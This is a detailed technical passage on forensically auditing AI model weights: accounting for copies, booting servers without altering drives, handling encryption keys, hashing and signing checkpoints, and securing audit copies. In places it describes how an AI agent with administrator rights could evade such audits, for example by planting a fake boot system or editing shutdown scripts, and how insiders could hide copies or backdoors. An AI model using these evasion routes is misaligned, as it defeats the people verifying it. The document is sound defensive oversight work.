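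| A machine read 2 TB of weights, but no job accounts for it | Someone copied the weights elsewhere | A backup, or a move to cheaper drives |
| A key is in use, but no file in the catalogue needs it | An encrypted copy is in storage that the developer did not list | The key protects other data |
| The regular series of checkpoints has a gap | Someone removed particular checkpoints | A failed save or a rewound run |
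| The drives are fuller than the catalogue implies | Some files do not appear in the catalogue | Duplicate chunks, or deleted data that the system has not yet cleared |

The disk space comparison in the last row is weak evidence. On a system the size of Meta's, a 2 TB copy would occupy less than 0.001% of the space, far below the normal discrepancy. The job records and access logs are better evidence because reading or writing a checkpoint is a large and distinctive event.

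Low-traffic copies need particular attention. A search that starts from the busiest services can miss a checkpoint that only a few researchers use, like the one OpenAI found late in July 2026.

All four kinds of record normally come from the developer, and an intruder or agent with administrator rights might be able to change several of them. The auditor should export all four at the same time and look for at least one record that the developer does not control. If the developer keeps backups with a cloud company, that company's bills and access logs would be a good choice.

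### Hidden copies and claims of deletion

Even if the records match perfectly, they account only for the copies that left a trace in them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, accepts that once a model exists, its weights can be "copied undetectably". A full checkpoint can fit on a single drive. Each drive in DeepSeek's storage servers could hold 15.36 TB, enough for the entire 14 TB training checkpoint or seven copies of the 2 TB weights. Someone could fill such a drive, unplug it and put it in a drawer. Complete access logs might record the original read, but the unplugged drive would generate no further records.

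Shavit proposes looking for evidence in the AI chips instead. Their firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a matching training record for each snapshot. A snapshot without a match would suggest an undeclared model. This method could expose a secret training run, but not a spare copy of a declared model. Shavit also notes that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

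A developer's claim to have deleted a model raises the same problem. The deleted data may still be recoverable, and other copies may survive in cloud backups, on the drives of training and serving machines, or under another path if the shards were rearranged. Fine-tuned derivatives can also preserve much of what the original model could do. OpenAI appears to have recognised this, since on July 25, 2026 it stopped training and running both its research model and the model's derivatives.

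Destroying the encryption key is the strongest form of deletion available, because it makes every copy under that key unreadable, including copies nobody has found. However, it has no effect on a copy that someone saved without encryption or under a different key, and it fails if anyone kept the old key. Serving machines have to decrypt the weights to use them, so at least some of the developer's systems will have been able to make such a copy.

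An auditor can still watch the developer delete the known copies and destroy the keys, and can check afterwards that no recorded job loads the model. The audit report should list the systems and dates it covers, the copies the auditor found, and any unexplained mismatches. The auditor can then report finding no other copy in those systems, which is a narrower claim than that no other copy exists.

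## Booting a separate environment without writing to the storage

After picking a machine from the inventory, the auditor needs to start it from external media and read its drives without changing them. The auditor first records the machine's state and secures the encryption keys, then starts the machine from verified media, stops the new system from using the drives automatically, sets them to read-only, checks that the protection works, and reads the raw devices. This requires care because most forensic boot discs run Linux, and several ordinary Linux features write to a drive soon after finding it.

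### Before the restart

A restart erases the machine's memory, so the auditor first records what only the running system can show, such as its processes, network connections, mounted file systems, drive arrays and clock. SWGDE's usual order starts with processes and network connections. It recommends copying the memory last if doing so could make the machine unstable. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that copying memory requires running a program on the suspect machine, which alters memory and disk and might introduce malicious code. All these records also pass through the suspect kernel, so they are useful mainly as claims to compare with the drives later.

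The auditor must then choose how to stop the machine. A normal shutdown runs the machine's shutdown scripts, which an intruder or an AI agent could have edited to delete files. Cutting the power avoids the scripts, but it loses any data not yet written to storage and leaves the file system inconsistent. If AI agents may have controlled the machine, cutting the power is usually the better choice, as long as no job is saving a checkpoint and the auditor already has the encryption keys.

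### Encryption keys

SWGDE lists four levels at which an examiner may find encryption: device, volume, container and file. Each can have its own key, so unlocking a drive may reveal only a folder of encrypted shards.

Volume encryption software typically encrypts every sector with a volume key, then stores that key on the same disk, encrypted under a second key. On many machines the second key comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that lets the machine unlock its disk without anyone typing a password.

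The TPM ties the key to particular software. At each start, the firmware hashes the next piece of software before running it, and that software does the same for the piece after it. The TPM combines each hash with the contents of a register:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

Here H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it directly, so the final value depends on every component and their order. The developer seals the second key to the value that its normal system produces. The chip then decrypts the key only while the register holds that value.

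The auditor's boot media contains different software, so the register ends up with a different value and the TPM does not release the key. Turning off Secure Boot, which restricts what software a machine can start, can have the same effect, because the firmware also measures that setting. SWGDE warns that changing this setting on a machine with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, may cause the stored keys to be lost. Without the separate recovery key, the data may be permanently inaccessible. Moving the drive to another machine doesn't help, because the TPM stays in the original one. SWGDE also advises against removing drives in this situation.

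A data centre may use a key server instead. The machine sends the server its register values, signed by the TPM, and the server returns the key only if the values match those of an approved system. With either arrangement, an auditor who boots a different system finds a drive of the right size, filled with apparently random data and no recognisable file system. The auditor could copy the drive exactly, but nobody could read the copy until the key holder cooperated. The developer probably encrypted the drive to stop thieves from reading its data by the same method.

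The key holder can cooperate in two main ways. One is to supply a recovery key, which works without the TPM. The auditor should test this key before the shutdown, ideally by copying the small header that holds the encrypted volume key to a separate machine and trying to unlock it there. The other way is to approve the auditor's boot system in advance. The developer computes the register value that the auditor's media will produce, then seals a copy of the key to that value or adds the value to the key server's list. This takes more preparation, but the developer never has to hand over a key that works elsewhere.

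A third option is to copy the data while the original system is running and the disk is unlocked. SWGDE accepts live acquisition for encrypted machines because it may be the only opportunity to get the data. In this audit, however, the auditor would again be reading the disk through the suspect kernel.

Self-encrypting drives encrypt data in their own hardware and lock when they lose power. The Portland State University course page *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* therefore recommends imaging them while they are unlocked. It also cites a 2019 finding that some of these drives stored their keys unprotected, but an auditor should not rely on such a flaw. Some file systems write new data to new locations instead of overwriting the old, so unencrypted blocks from before the developer turned on encryption may still be on the disk.

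A dishonest developer could supply a useless key, but there is practically no chance that a wrong key would turn the stored data into a different working model. A 512-bit key allows 2^512 ways of decrypting a drive, whereas a 2 TB file can have 2^(16 trillion) different contents. However, the developer could have prepared two encrypted volumes and supplied the key to only one. The other would look like unused space filled with random data.

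### Starting from outside media

Most modern machines start through firmware called UEFI. With Secure Boot on, UEFI runs only software with a trusted signature, which can prevent a home-made forensic disc from booting. SWGDE suggests turning Secure Boot off where the firmware allows it. Otherwise, the examiner can remove the drive and image it elsewhere, copy the data from the running system, or start from media that UEFI accepts, such as Microsoft's Windows PE.

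SWGDE's text on this point is out of date. Its 2025 version names two signed Linux kernels, from Ubuntu 12.10 and Fedora 18, and states that no forensic distribution has adopted either. DRIFT Linux, a newer forensic system, boots with Secure Boot enabled. An auditor who uses signed media can leave Secure Boot enabled, but keys that depend on the exact software booted will still be unavailable.

A computer started from a boot disc can still end up running software from the suspect drive. Many Linux boot discs load a kernel first and then run scripts that search every attached drive for a file containing the rest of the system. According to Forensics Wiki's *Forensic live cd issues*, the scripts on many Ubuntu-based discs did not check whether the file they found was authentic. If someone planted a fake system file on the suspect drive, the disc might load it and run its code with full control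 of the machine. The auditor would believe that a clean system was running and might see nothing on the screen to suggest otherwise.

Forensics Wiki lists ten Linux releases with this weakness, seven based on Ubuntu and three on Knoppix. They date from around 2010, and current discs may be better. An AI agent with administrator rights could plant such a file, so the auditor should test the disc by starting it on a spare machine whose drive contains a harmless fake of one. A safer design puts the whole system into one signed file and never searches the other drives.

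### Keeping the new system from writing

The disc's own system can also damage the evidence. In *Linux for computer forensic investigators*, Suhanov (2009) wrote that a forensic boot system must not mount file systems, activate swap space or assemble software RAID arrays on the evidence drives without the user's permission. Swap space is disk space that the system uses as extra memory, so activating it can overwrite whatever was there. None of the five boot discs Suhanov tested activated it without permission, but some discs mounted the evidence drives while starting, before the user could intervene.

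Mounting a disk can change it even in read-only mode because of the journal, a log of changes that the file system was about to make. If the machine stopped abruptly, the next system to mount the disk may write those changes to it. In Suhanov's example, Linux reported that a read-only file system needed recovery and that "write access will be enabled during recovery". Afterwards, the disk's "last written" time had moved from 17:41 to 18:02, and the flag showing that it needed recovery was gone. An auditor who has cut the power should expect the journal to contain unfinished changes.

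On Linux's ext3 and ext4 file systems, mounting a disk can destroy records of deleted files as well as a timestamp. When someone deletes a file that a program has open, the contents stay on the disk until the program closes it. If the power fails first, the file system still has a record of where the contents are, but Forensics Wiki warns that mounting the disk removes that record even in read-only mode. If the deleted file was a checkpoint that a serving program was still using, mounting the disk would discard the easiest way to recover it.

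Mount options can prevent some of these writes. On ext3 and ext4, "noload" skips the journal, but Forensics Wiki found no option that preserves the records of deleted files. It recommends a read-only loop device, an extra layer that presents the disk to the file system and rejects writes. An auditor who copies the raw disk and examines only the copy avoids the problem. That may be impossible if the audit's terms allow copying only selected files.

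Assembling a mirrored array, which keeps the same data on two drives, can also write to those drives. If they differ, as they may after a power cut, Linux can copy one over the other. CGSecurity's *Forensics*, from the publisher of a data recovery program, lists this as one way that simply connecting a disk can change it. The same can happen with mirrored volumes under the Logical Volume Manager (LVM), which combines drives into larger volumes.

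The array's status will show a resynchronisation in progress, but by then Linux may already have overwritten the older version of a shard. Portland State University recommends imaging each member drive at a minimum, and the assembled array if possible. To rebuild the array from separate images, the auditor needs the drive order, RAID level, block size, starting position and, for some levels, the pattern of the parity data used to replace a lost drive. Linux can read this information from its own software arrays without assembling them.

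The next layer of protection is to mark every drive as read-only in the kernel, using a command such as blockdev. According to a Portland State University page, the kernel then rejects writes from any source. But the same page recommends a kernel patch to catch writes that bypass the setting, and an investigator's report gives an example of such a write.

In *LVM and RO device/partition(s)*, Patatetom (2023) described a system that marked each drive as read-only as soon as it appeared, but LVM modified the drives anyway. Zdenek Kabelac, an LVM developer, replied that LVM's part of the kernel could bypass any read-only protection and that activating a RAID volume updates its metadata. The kernel had once blocked writes to read-only devices, but this broke snapshots in older versions of LVM, so kernel developers partly withdrew the block, as Torvalds explained in *Partially revert "block"*.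 Kernels with the partial reversal log a warning about such a write and then carry it out.

This evidence is stronger than the general statement because it includes an observed change and a developer's explanation. The read-only mark is still worth setting because it stops many mistakes, but the auditor should also turn off LVM activation. Forensics Wiki's *Linux write blocker* describes a patch that adds the missing check at a lower level. Patatetom's workaround was to send every write to a temporary layer, so LVM appeared to change the drive without touching it.

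### Write blockers and solid-state drives

A hardware write blocker avoids most of these problems because it is a separate device between the computer and the drive. The US National Institute of Justice's *Test Results Hardware Write Block Device FastBloc FE (USB Interface)* lists four requirements for passing a standard test. The blocker must not send the drive any command that modifies data. It must return the data the computer requests, pass on information about the drive's size and layout unchanged, and report the drive's errors.

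Some write blockers have failed. NIST (2012) described tests of three from leading manufacturers. With one, a sector on the test drives kept changing. A blocker also let data through its USB connection when the tester used the WRITE 16 command, although the manufacturer has since fixed this. NIST was somewhat reassured that the operating systems it had tested used WRITE 10 instead. But WRITE 10 cannot reach past about 2 TB on a drive with ordinary 512-byte sectors, so an operating system might well use WRITE 16 on a drive big enough for a frontier checkpoint.

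SEC Consult's *Forensics gone wrong?*, which includes a test file from June 2025, reports a more recent failure. When the testers used a write blocker with virtual machines, it let writes through and corrupted the evidence. With a physical machine, it protected the drive but temporarily stored the attempted writes and showed them as if they had been made to the drive. An examiner who hashed the drive through that blocker could therefore get a different hash even though the data on the drive had not changed.

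Frontier servers often use NVMe drives, a fast type of solid-state drive that older write blockers cannot connect to. NVMe write blockers exist, but no NIST test result for one appears to be public. NIST's *Hardware Write Block* (2017), an index page updated in February 2026, notes that some reports are temporarily unavailable, so a report on an NVMe blocker may exist.

NVMe blockers are also slow because they convert the drive's connection to USB. At 500 MB per second, a typical speed in Portland State University's examples, reading a 15.36 TB drive like those in DeepSeek's storage servers would take about eight and a half hours. Over a direct PCIe 4.0 connection, the theoretical minimum is about half an hour. The speed difference is a good reason to boot the server into a separate environment and read its drives in place, but the auditor then depends on software to prevent writes.

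No write blocker can stop a solid-state drive from changing itself. When a user deletes a file, the operating system can send a TRIM command, which tells the drive which blocks are free. The drive's controller erases those blocks later, on its own schedule, and resumes erasing as soon as the drive has power. Bell and Boddington (2010) asked in *Solid State Drives* whether this was the beginning of the end for current methods of forensic recovery. Portland State University cites research in which at most about 27% of deleted blocks survived with TRIM on, compared with nearly all without it.

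The controller doesn't change the contents of existing files, so a checkpoint that the file system still lists is safe. A deleted checkpoint might disappear while the auditor is copying the drive. If it did, zeros would appear where an earlier reading found data, and the whole-drive hash would change while the hashes of the current files stayed the same. The auditor should start copying soon after power-on and hash the files separately from the drive.

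### Testing the boot disc

In *Testing the Forensic Soundness of Forensic Examination Environments on Bootable Media* (2014), Mohamed, Marrington and colleagues tested whether boot discs change a computer's hard disk. They used identical old laptops with Windows XP and 40 GB hard disks. For each test, they removed the hard disk, imaged it through a hardware write blocker and put it back. They then started the laptop from a boot disc, mounted the hard disk as read-only, searched it for keywords and shut the laptop down. Finally, they imaged the hard disk again in the same way and compared the SHA-1 hashes of the two images. The hashes differed for all three boot discs.

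| Boot disc | What had changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knoppix 7.0 | Access times of three file system records and a program's sound file | Unacceptable, partly because it also let the testers create files on the "read-only" disk |
| Helix3 Pro 2009R3 | Access times of system files | Acceptable, because the changes were small and predictable |
| Kali 1.0 | Access times of four system files | Unacceptable, because it had mounted the disk with write access while starting |

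These changes would not have altered any weights, but they would matter if the auditor wanted to know when someone last read a checkpoint. They would also invalidate any comparison of whole-disk hashes.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Mohamed and colleagues mounted the disk in every test, so they did not measure what happens when an examiner starts the machine and reads only the raw device, and they could not separate the effects of booting from those of mounting. The boot discs they tested are now more than a decade old, and the tests did not cover Linux file systems, solid-state drives or arrays. Later work has examined individual faults, such as the LVM writes, but there seems to be no comparable test of current boot discs on server hardware.

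The verdict on Helix3 Pro also needs a qualification, because the same release is on Forensics Wiki's list of discs that could load a fake system from the evidence drive. Mohamed and colleagues tested for accidental changes in a setup no one had tampered with, but an auditor may face someone who has prepared the drive to load such a system.

Their method is nevertheless a good template. Before the audit, the auditor should repeat it on a spare server with the same kind of drives and arrays, once reading only the raw devices and once using whatever mounting the audit will require. The spare should include a file system with an unfinished journal and a mirrored array whose drives disagree. Forensics Wiki criticizes earlier tests for using clean file systems, which pass easily because they need no recovery. On the day of the audit, the auditor should confirm before copying that no evidence drive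 is mounted, no swap space or array is active, and the kernel log contains no recovery or write warnings.

The auditor can then read the raw devices, but a drive may not expose all its sectors. Older types of drive can reserve a hidden area at the end and report a smaller capacity. SWGDE cautions that verification may miss such areas, because the acquisition tool may never have read them. In Portland State University's example, the hidden area was 2,113 sectors, or about 1 MB. An area large enough to hide a 2 TB checkpoint would take up a large share of the drive, so the auditor could detect it by comparing the reported capacity with the manufacturer's figure. An NVMe drive can be divided into sections called namespaces, and the auditor should use the controller to list all of them, including any that are not attached.

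### Storage clusters

Everything so far assumes that the weights are on drives inside the machine. SWGDE's caveat about complex disk arrays applies even more strongly to a distributed file system. If the auditor reboots only a training machine, the storage servers' software still handles every read, and a rootkit on those servers could hide a checkpoint or substitute another. Portland State University makes the same point about network storage that appears as a raw disk, where the examiner has to trust the storage device's firmware not to alter the data.

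The auditor can move the clean system closer to the drives, at a price:

| Method | Software that could still deceive the auditor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot one training or serving machine | Everything on the storage servers | One machine out of use |
| Reboot the storage servers | Firmware in the servers and drives | The file system stops, or loses part of its capacity |
| Detach the drives and read them elsewhere | Firmware in the drives | Handling perhaps thousands of drives, which may not unlock in another machine |
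| Attach a storage snapshot to a clean machine | Everything in the storage system that makes the snapshot | Little disruption |

A snapshot preserves the contents of the storage at one moment. The storage system keeps the old version of any block that changes later, so training can continue while the auditor reads. This prevents the mix of old and new shards that can result from copying a live file system. The auditor can also attach the snapshot to a machine they choose. A snapshot is the best option when the suspect software is on the training or serving machines, because there is then no particular reason to expect the storage system to return false data. It does not help if an intruder or the developer controls the storage system.

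Rebooting the storage servers deals with that threat but leaves the auditor with raw fragments of files. To reassemble them, the auditor needs the file system's database and a trustworthy copy of its software, which may have to be built from the developer's source code. In a system like DeepSeek's, which keeps identical copies of data on several drives, the developer could take one server from each group offline at a time while the others continue to answer requests. The developer would first have to stop any automatic rebuilding, or the system might rewrite the drives when the server returned.

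It may be more practical for the auditor to copy the checkpoint from a snapshot, then read a random sample of fragments directly from separately booted servers or detached drives and compare them with the copy. If a fraction f of the fragments differ and the auditor checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one difference is approximately 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the storage system had substituted a different checkpoint, almost every fragment of the weights would differ, and checking a few would reveal the substitution. A small edit is much harder to find. Suppose the 2 TB of weights are stored in 2 million fragments of 1 MB and only one differs. Checking 1,000 fragments would have a 0.05% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore good evidence of which checkpoint the auditor received, but weak evidence that every byte is correct.

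### Firmware

All four methods still depend on firmware. Eclypsium's *Unpacking NIST Hardware and Firmware Security Failure Scenarios* describes a NIST report that lists 98 ways attackers could exploit weaknesses in hardware, firmware and their supply chains.

The server's UEFI firmware runs before the auditor's disc and could alter the clean kernel as it loads. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and present a disc image to it over the network. This is convenient for starting hundreds of servers, but it puts more of the developer's equipment between the auditor and the boot media. The auditor should attach the media directly where possible, and compare the installed firmware with the manufacturer's published version using a tool that does not rely on the firmware's own report.

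The drive's controller is harder to check because it handles every read, even after the auditor moves the drive to another machine. Malicious firmware would need space to store a whole substitute model, but a 15.36 TB drive has plenty. Changing a few bytes in each read would need almost no space. Specialists can sometimes bypass the normal firmware and read the memory chips through a manufacturer's diagnostic mode, but Portland State University describes this as expensive and different for each family of controllers. If the drive encrypts its data, the chips will contain only encrypted data.

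For most audits, it's reasonable to trust the drive firmware and state that assumption in the report, because writing firmware that recognises a checkpoint and falsifies it consistently is much harder than changing a file. An audit at the highest assurance level would need stronger measures, such as using drives that the auditor bought and checked before the developer stored any weights on them.

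### Boot media that both sides can trust

The auditor cannot rely on a boot disc from the developer, because it could contain the same doctored kernel as the server. The developer also has good reason to distrust a disc from the auditor, because the disc will have full control of a machine that holds some of the company's most valuable files. A hidden program on the disc could copy the weights or leave something on the machine.

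A reproducible build addresses both concerns. The two sides agree on the source code, the compiler and every setting, and arrange the build so that it always produces the same file, bit for bit. Each side then builds the disc image on its own computers, and they compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither side has added anything to its own build, although both could still have missed something malicious in the shared source code or compiler.

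Bitscout is an open-source tool for making forensic boot discs. Users build the disc themselves, choose its components and avoid proprietary programs. The owner of the examined machine can also watch the examiner's session live or replay a recording. The two sides would still have to test whether building the disc repeatedly from the same inspectable parts produces identical copies.

When the developer and auditor inspect the disc together, they should focus on what it can do. The developer will want to remove network drivers and limit where the copying program can write. The auditor will want to confirm that the disc doesn't mount drives, assemble arrays or search either for system files. Both tasks are easier when the disc has few components, so a purpose-built disc is better than a general forensic one with hundreds of tools.

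Someone could swap or alter the physical disc after the agreed image is written to it. To guard against this, the two sides can make 20 identical copies, choose one at random for the audit, and let each side take some of the other 19 to examine on its own equipment. If someone doctors one copy, the auditor has a 1 in 20 chance of using it. If they doctor more than one, at least one will be among the other 19, where a careful inspection should find it. To make the choice fair, each side can secretly write down a number from 1 to 20. They then reveal the numbers together and add them, subtracting 20 if the total is above 20, so that neither side can control the result alone.

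Write-once optical discs suit this procedure better than USB sticks because a USB stick contains its own controller, which could in principle return one set of files during inspection and another when a server boots from it. An optical disc has no controller, although the drive that reads it does.

The TPM can add evidence about what ran. Because both sides have the same image, they can calculate in advance the register value it should produce. After the boot, the TPM signs the actual value together with a new random number from the auditor, so that nobody can replay an old answer. If the value matches, the auditor has evidence that the agreed system started, and the developer's key server can release the disk key only to that system. The check still relies on the TPM and on the first firmware that sends it measurements.

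## Copying the weights, proving the copy and keeping it secure

Once the auditor can read the drives, they can take full images or copy only the checkpoint files in the inventory. A full image preserves deleted checkpoints and the file system's records of when files changed, but it can also expose training data, source code, passwords and users' conversations. Copying only the listed files misses anything left out of the inventory, but it leaves much less data to protect.

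SWGDE accepts targeted collection when the volume of data, the legal scope, limited bandwidth or the need to keep a business running makes a full image impractical. All four reasons could apply here. The auditor can preserve timestamps and permissions, which ordinary copying can lose, by copying the files into a forensic container, a file format that stores such details with the data. After an incident, the auditor may do best to take full images of the compromised servers' system drives, which are fairly small and may hold an intruder's files, and a targeted collection from the shared storage.

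The collection should include the weight files and the other files the model needs, which are its configuration, its tokenizer (which divides text into the units the model reads) and usually a template that arranges a conversation into a single text. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that developers often leave out when they sign a model. An auditor who copied only the weights could verify every weight and still miss such a change.

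Targeted collection also requires interpreting the file system, even when the auditor reads the raw device to avoid mounting it. A raw device is a series of numbered blocks, and only the file system records which blocks belong to which file. To find a checkpoint without mounting, the auditor needs a separate program that reads those records and reassembles the files. The Sleuth Kit, the set of tools behind Autopsy, does this for ext4 and several other file systems. The auditor then has to trust that program's interpretation instead of the kernel's.

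The two interpretations can differ. If the machine stopped abruptly, the latest changes may exist only in the journal, and a program that ignores the journal could show an older version of a folder. The auditor can check for this by extracting the checkpoint with two independently written programs and comparing the hashes. This won't work if the developer built its own file system, because nobody else is likely to have written a program that reads it. In that case, the auditor has to copy from a snapshot through the developer's software and spot-check the fragments.

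### How long copying and hashing take

The table below continues the trillion-parameter example, assuming that the auditor can copy 5 GB per second and that the developer's whole storage system holds 10 PB.

| Data | Copying at 5 GB/s | Hashing at 1.2 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, 2 TB | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint, 14 TB | 47 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Whole storage system, 10 PB | 23 days | 96 days |

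The hashing speed comes from a benchmark in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025). On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds, and hashing the 2,276 GB of files published with Llama 3.1 405B took 1,941 seconds. The drives were the bottleneck. The same machine hashed a 48 GB model in under two seconds, about 28 GB per second, because the files fitted in its memory. With enough processors and drives that deliver 5 GB per second, an auditor should be able to hash the weights about as fast as they can copy them.

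NIST's procedure hashes the original, the copy and then the original again, which takes four passes including the copying. At 5 GB per second, that takes 27 minutes for the final weights and just over three hours for the training checkpoint. Hashing the data as it streams to the copy would save a pass, and SWGDE accepts this as a basis for verification. Copying to slow drives could take much longer. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 69 minutes to save their 1 TB test file, and at that speed a 14 TB copy would take 16 hours.

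A full image of the storage system is possible in principle. Copying from many servers at once would cut the time from 23 days to hours, but someone would have to buy and protect another 10 PB of storage. For most audits, the choice is therefore between copying only the 2 TB of weights and copying the full 14 TB. The other 12 TB is mainly useful for resuming training, which few audit questions require. The auditor can hash that data on site and copy only the weights, which also reduces the amount of data that could be stolen.

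### Finding a changed block

A plain SHA-256 hash processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The work on one file therefore can't be divided among processors, and a mismatch shows only that something in the file is different. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves both problems. Suppose the 2 TB of weights are in 500 shards of 4 GB each:

1. The program divides every shard into 4,000 blocks of 1 MB and hashes each block.
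2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results. After 12 rounds, one hash remains for each shard.
3. It combines the 500 shard hashes in the same way, in a fixed order. After nine more rounds, one root hash covers the whole checkpoint.

If one byte changes, the hash of its block changes, and so do the 21 hashes above it, up to the root. An auditor with a reference tree can find the changed 1 MB block by starting at the root and following the mismatched hashes down one level at a time. The 2 million block hashes occupy only 64 MB, so the auditor can take them away on almost any device. The auditor can also compare any block read directly from a drive with its recorded hash, which makes the spot checks of storage fragments more useful.

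Ali and Cassioli (2026) explain in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* that the auditor cannot locate a change from the root alone, and also needs the original tree or an authentic copy from which to rebuild it. They concede that a signed list of hashes would locate a single change just as well. The tree's advantage is that one 32-byte value commits the developer to the entire list.

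A hash tree's root also differs from an ordinary file hash and depends on the block size. The auditor should record the block size and compute ordinary SHA-256 hashes during the same pass, because the developer may have kept only those. SWGDE recommends a NIST-approved hash algorithm. SHA-256 is approved, but BLAKE2, which some model-signing software also offers, is not.

GPUs can build hash trees very quickly. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed models already in GPU memory up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. The largest model they hashed was 8.6 GB. An auditor reading from drives would gain little from this, and would have to add a GPU driver to a boot disc that both sides want to keep small.

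### Hashing tensors instead of files

All these hashes depend on how the developer arranged the checkpoint into files. Suppose a small model has four tensors (arrays of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) named A, B, C and D. One job saves A and B in the first shard and C and D in the second. Another job saves A alone in the first shard and the rest in the second. The two sets of files contain the same model, but their shard hashes and roots all differ. At a developer like ByteDance, where resharding is routine, most mismatches between file hashes would have this harmless cause.

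The solution is to hash each tensor separately, whichever file it is in. Ali and Cassioli define the hash of a tensor roughly as follows:

tensor hash = H("tensor" ‖ name ‖ number type ‖ shape ‖ H(values))

H is SHA-256, and ‖ means concatenation. The shape gives the tensor's dimensions, such as 8 × 8. The program sorts the tensor hashes by name and builds a tree over them. The definition doesn't refer to files, so moving a tensor to another shard leaves its hash and the root unchanged.

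In Ali and Cassioli's tests, the program found the right tensor every time they changed one byte. Their largest model had only 80 tensors and was under 2 MB. They did not test resharding, although the result follows from the definition. On a frontier checkpoint, preparing the tensors would be the hardest part. Training software often splits one tensor across many GPUs, so the auditor has to join the pieces before hashing. Other software may rename tensors, merge several into one or store their values in a different order. The developer and auditor therefore need to agree in advance on a standard form for every tensor.

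Separate hashes also help when the weights really do differ. If a developer says it fine-tuned only the last few layers of a model, the hashes of all the earlier layers should be unchanged.

### Why converted copies need a different check

Converting a tensor to a smaller number format changes its hash, as Ali and Cassioli found when they converted one from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The hash would change even if it left out the number type, because conversion also changes the values. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625. Many different 32-bit numbers round to the same 16-bit number, so nobody can recover the original weights from the converted copy.

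The auditor can instead repeat the conversion from the verified original and compare the result with the serving copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could do this for models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers. They examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None contained all the information needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no place to record how the conversion program was built.

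Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of these repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. They had to supply the compiler setting that determines whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third and, for some models, the number format of each tensor. With these details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. Liu and Tsai also needed the original calibration file, which records how much each weight matters, because their recalculated version did not match it.

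The result of zero out of 198 is less discouraging for an audit because a frontier developer converts its own weights and can save the program, settings and calibration data. An auditor can require this in the contract. Liu and Tsai also found one compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

Accepting a near match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary differences between platforms. That would be 2 billion weights in a trillion-parameter model. Their statistical test also did not detect a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. An exact match is much stronger evidence, but only that the conversion was done correctly. A correct conversion may still reproduce a backdoor in the original weights.

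### Reference hashes and signatures

Without an earlier reference hash, hashing the copy shows only that it matches what the auditor found. A match with a reference hash can provide further evidence, depending on who recorded that hash and when.

| Origin of the reference hash | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer recorded it when training ended and gave it to the auditor | The weights have not changed since training | Whether someone interfered with the training |
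| The developer recorded it at release | The weights have not changed since release | Whether someone changed them between training and release |
| An auditor recorded it during an earlier audit | The weights have not changed since that audit | Anything that happened before it |
| The developer supplied it during the current audit | The developer and auditor have the same files | Whether these are the right files |

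*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because a malicious insider could alter it between training and publication, and suggests signing it again at publication. For an audit, the developer should record a hash at both points and for every serving copy. The developer can send these hashes to the auditor immediately without revealing the weights. If the developer has never recorded hashes, those from the first audit can at least serve as the reference for the second.

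A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a hash. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing models in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and puts one signature on the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change.

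The standard works with several kinds of key. Long-lived keys are a weakness because anyone who steals one can sign a malicious model. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids them. The signer proves their identity by logging in, receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes, signs the model and never needs the key again. Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not delete from. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, companies can watch this log for models that a rogue insider has signed in their name.

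Signing takes little time compared with hashing. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' benchmark, it added about half a second to the 32 minutes needed to hash the largest model. But adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*), and Google's Kaggle has integrated the standard (OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025)). On Hugging Face, fewer than 2% of models used an older signing option. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, still labelled the signing software an alpha version.

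These examples involve published models. A developer with secret weights could use the same standard with a private log, but it could rewrite the log unless someone outside the company kept copies. The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to receive every entry as the developer makes it.

A valid signature is also no evidence that a model is safe, because an insider authorized to sign models can sign a backdoored one.

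### Every copy is something to steal

A thief with a copy of a frontier model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If the copy made for an audit were stolen, the theft could do more harm than the problem the auditors were investigating.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which are mainly state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Once the auditor holds a copy, the weights are only as secure as the weaker site, so if the developer is at level 4 and the auditor at level 2,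 an attacker who wants the model will target the auditor.

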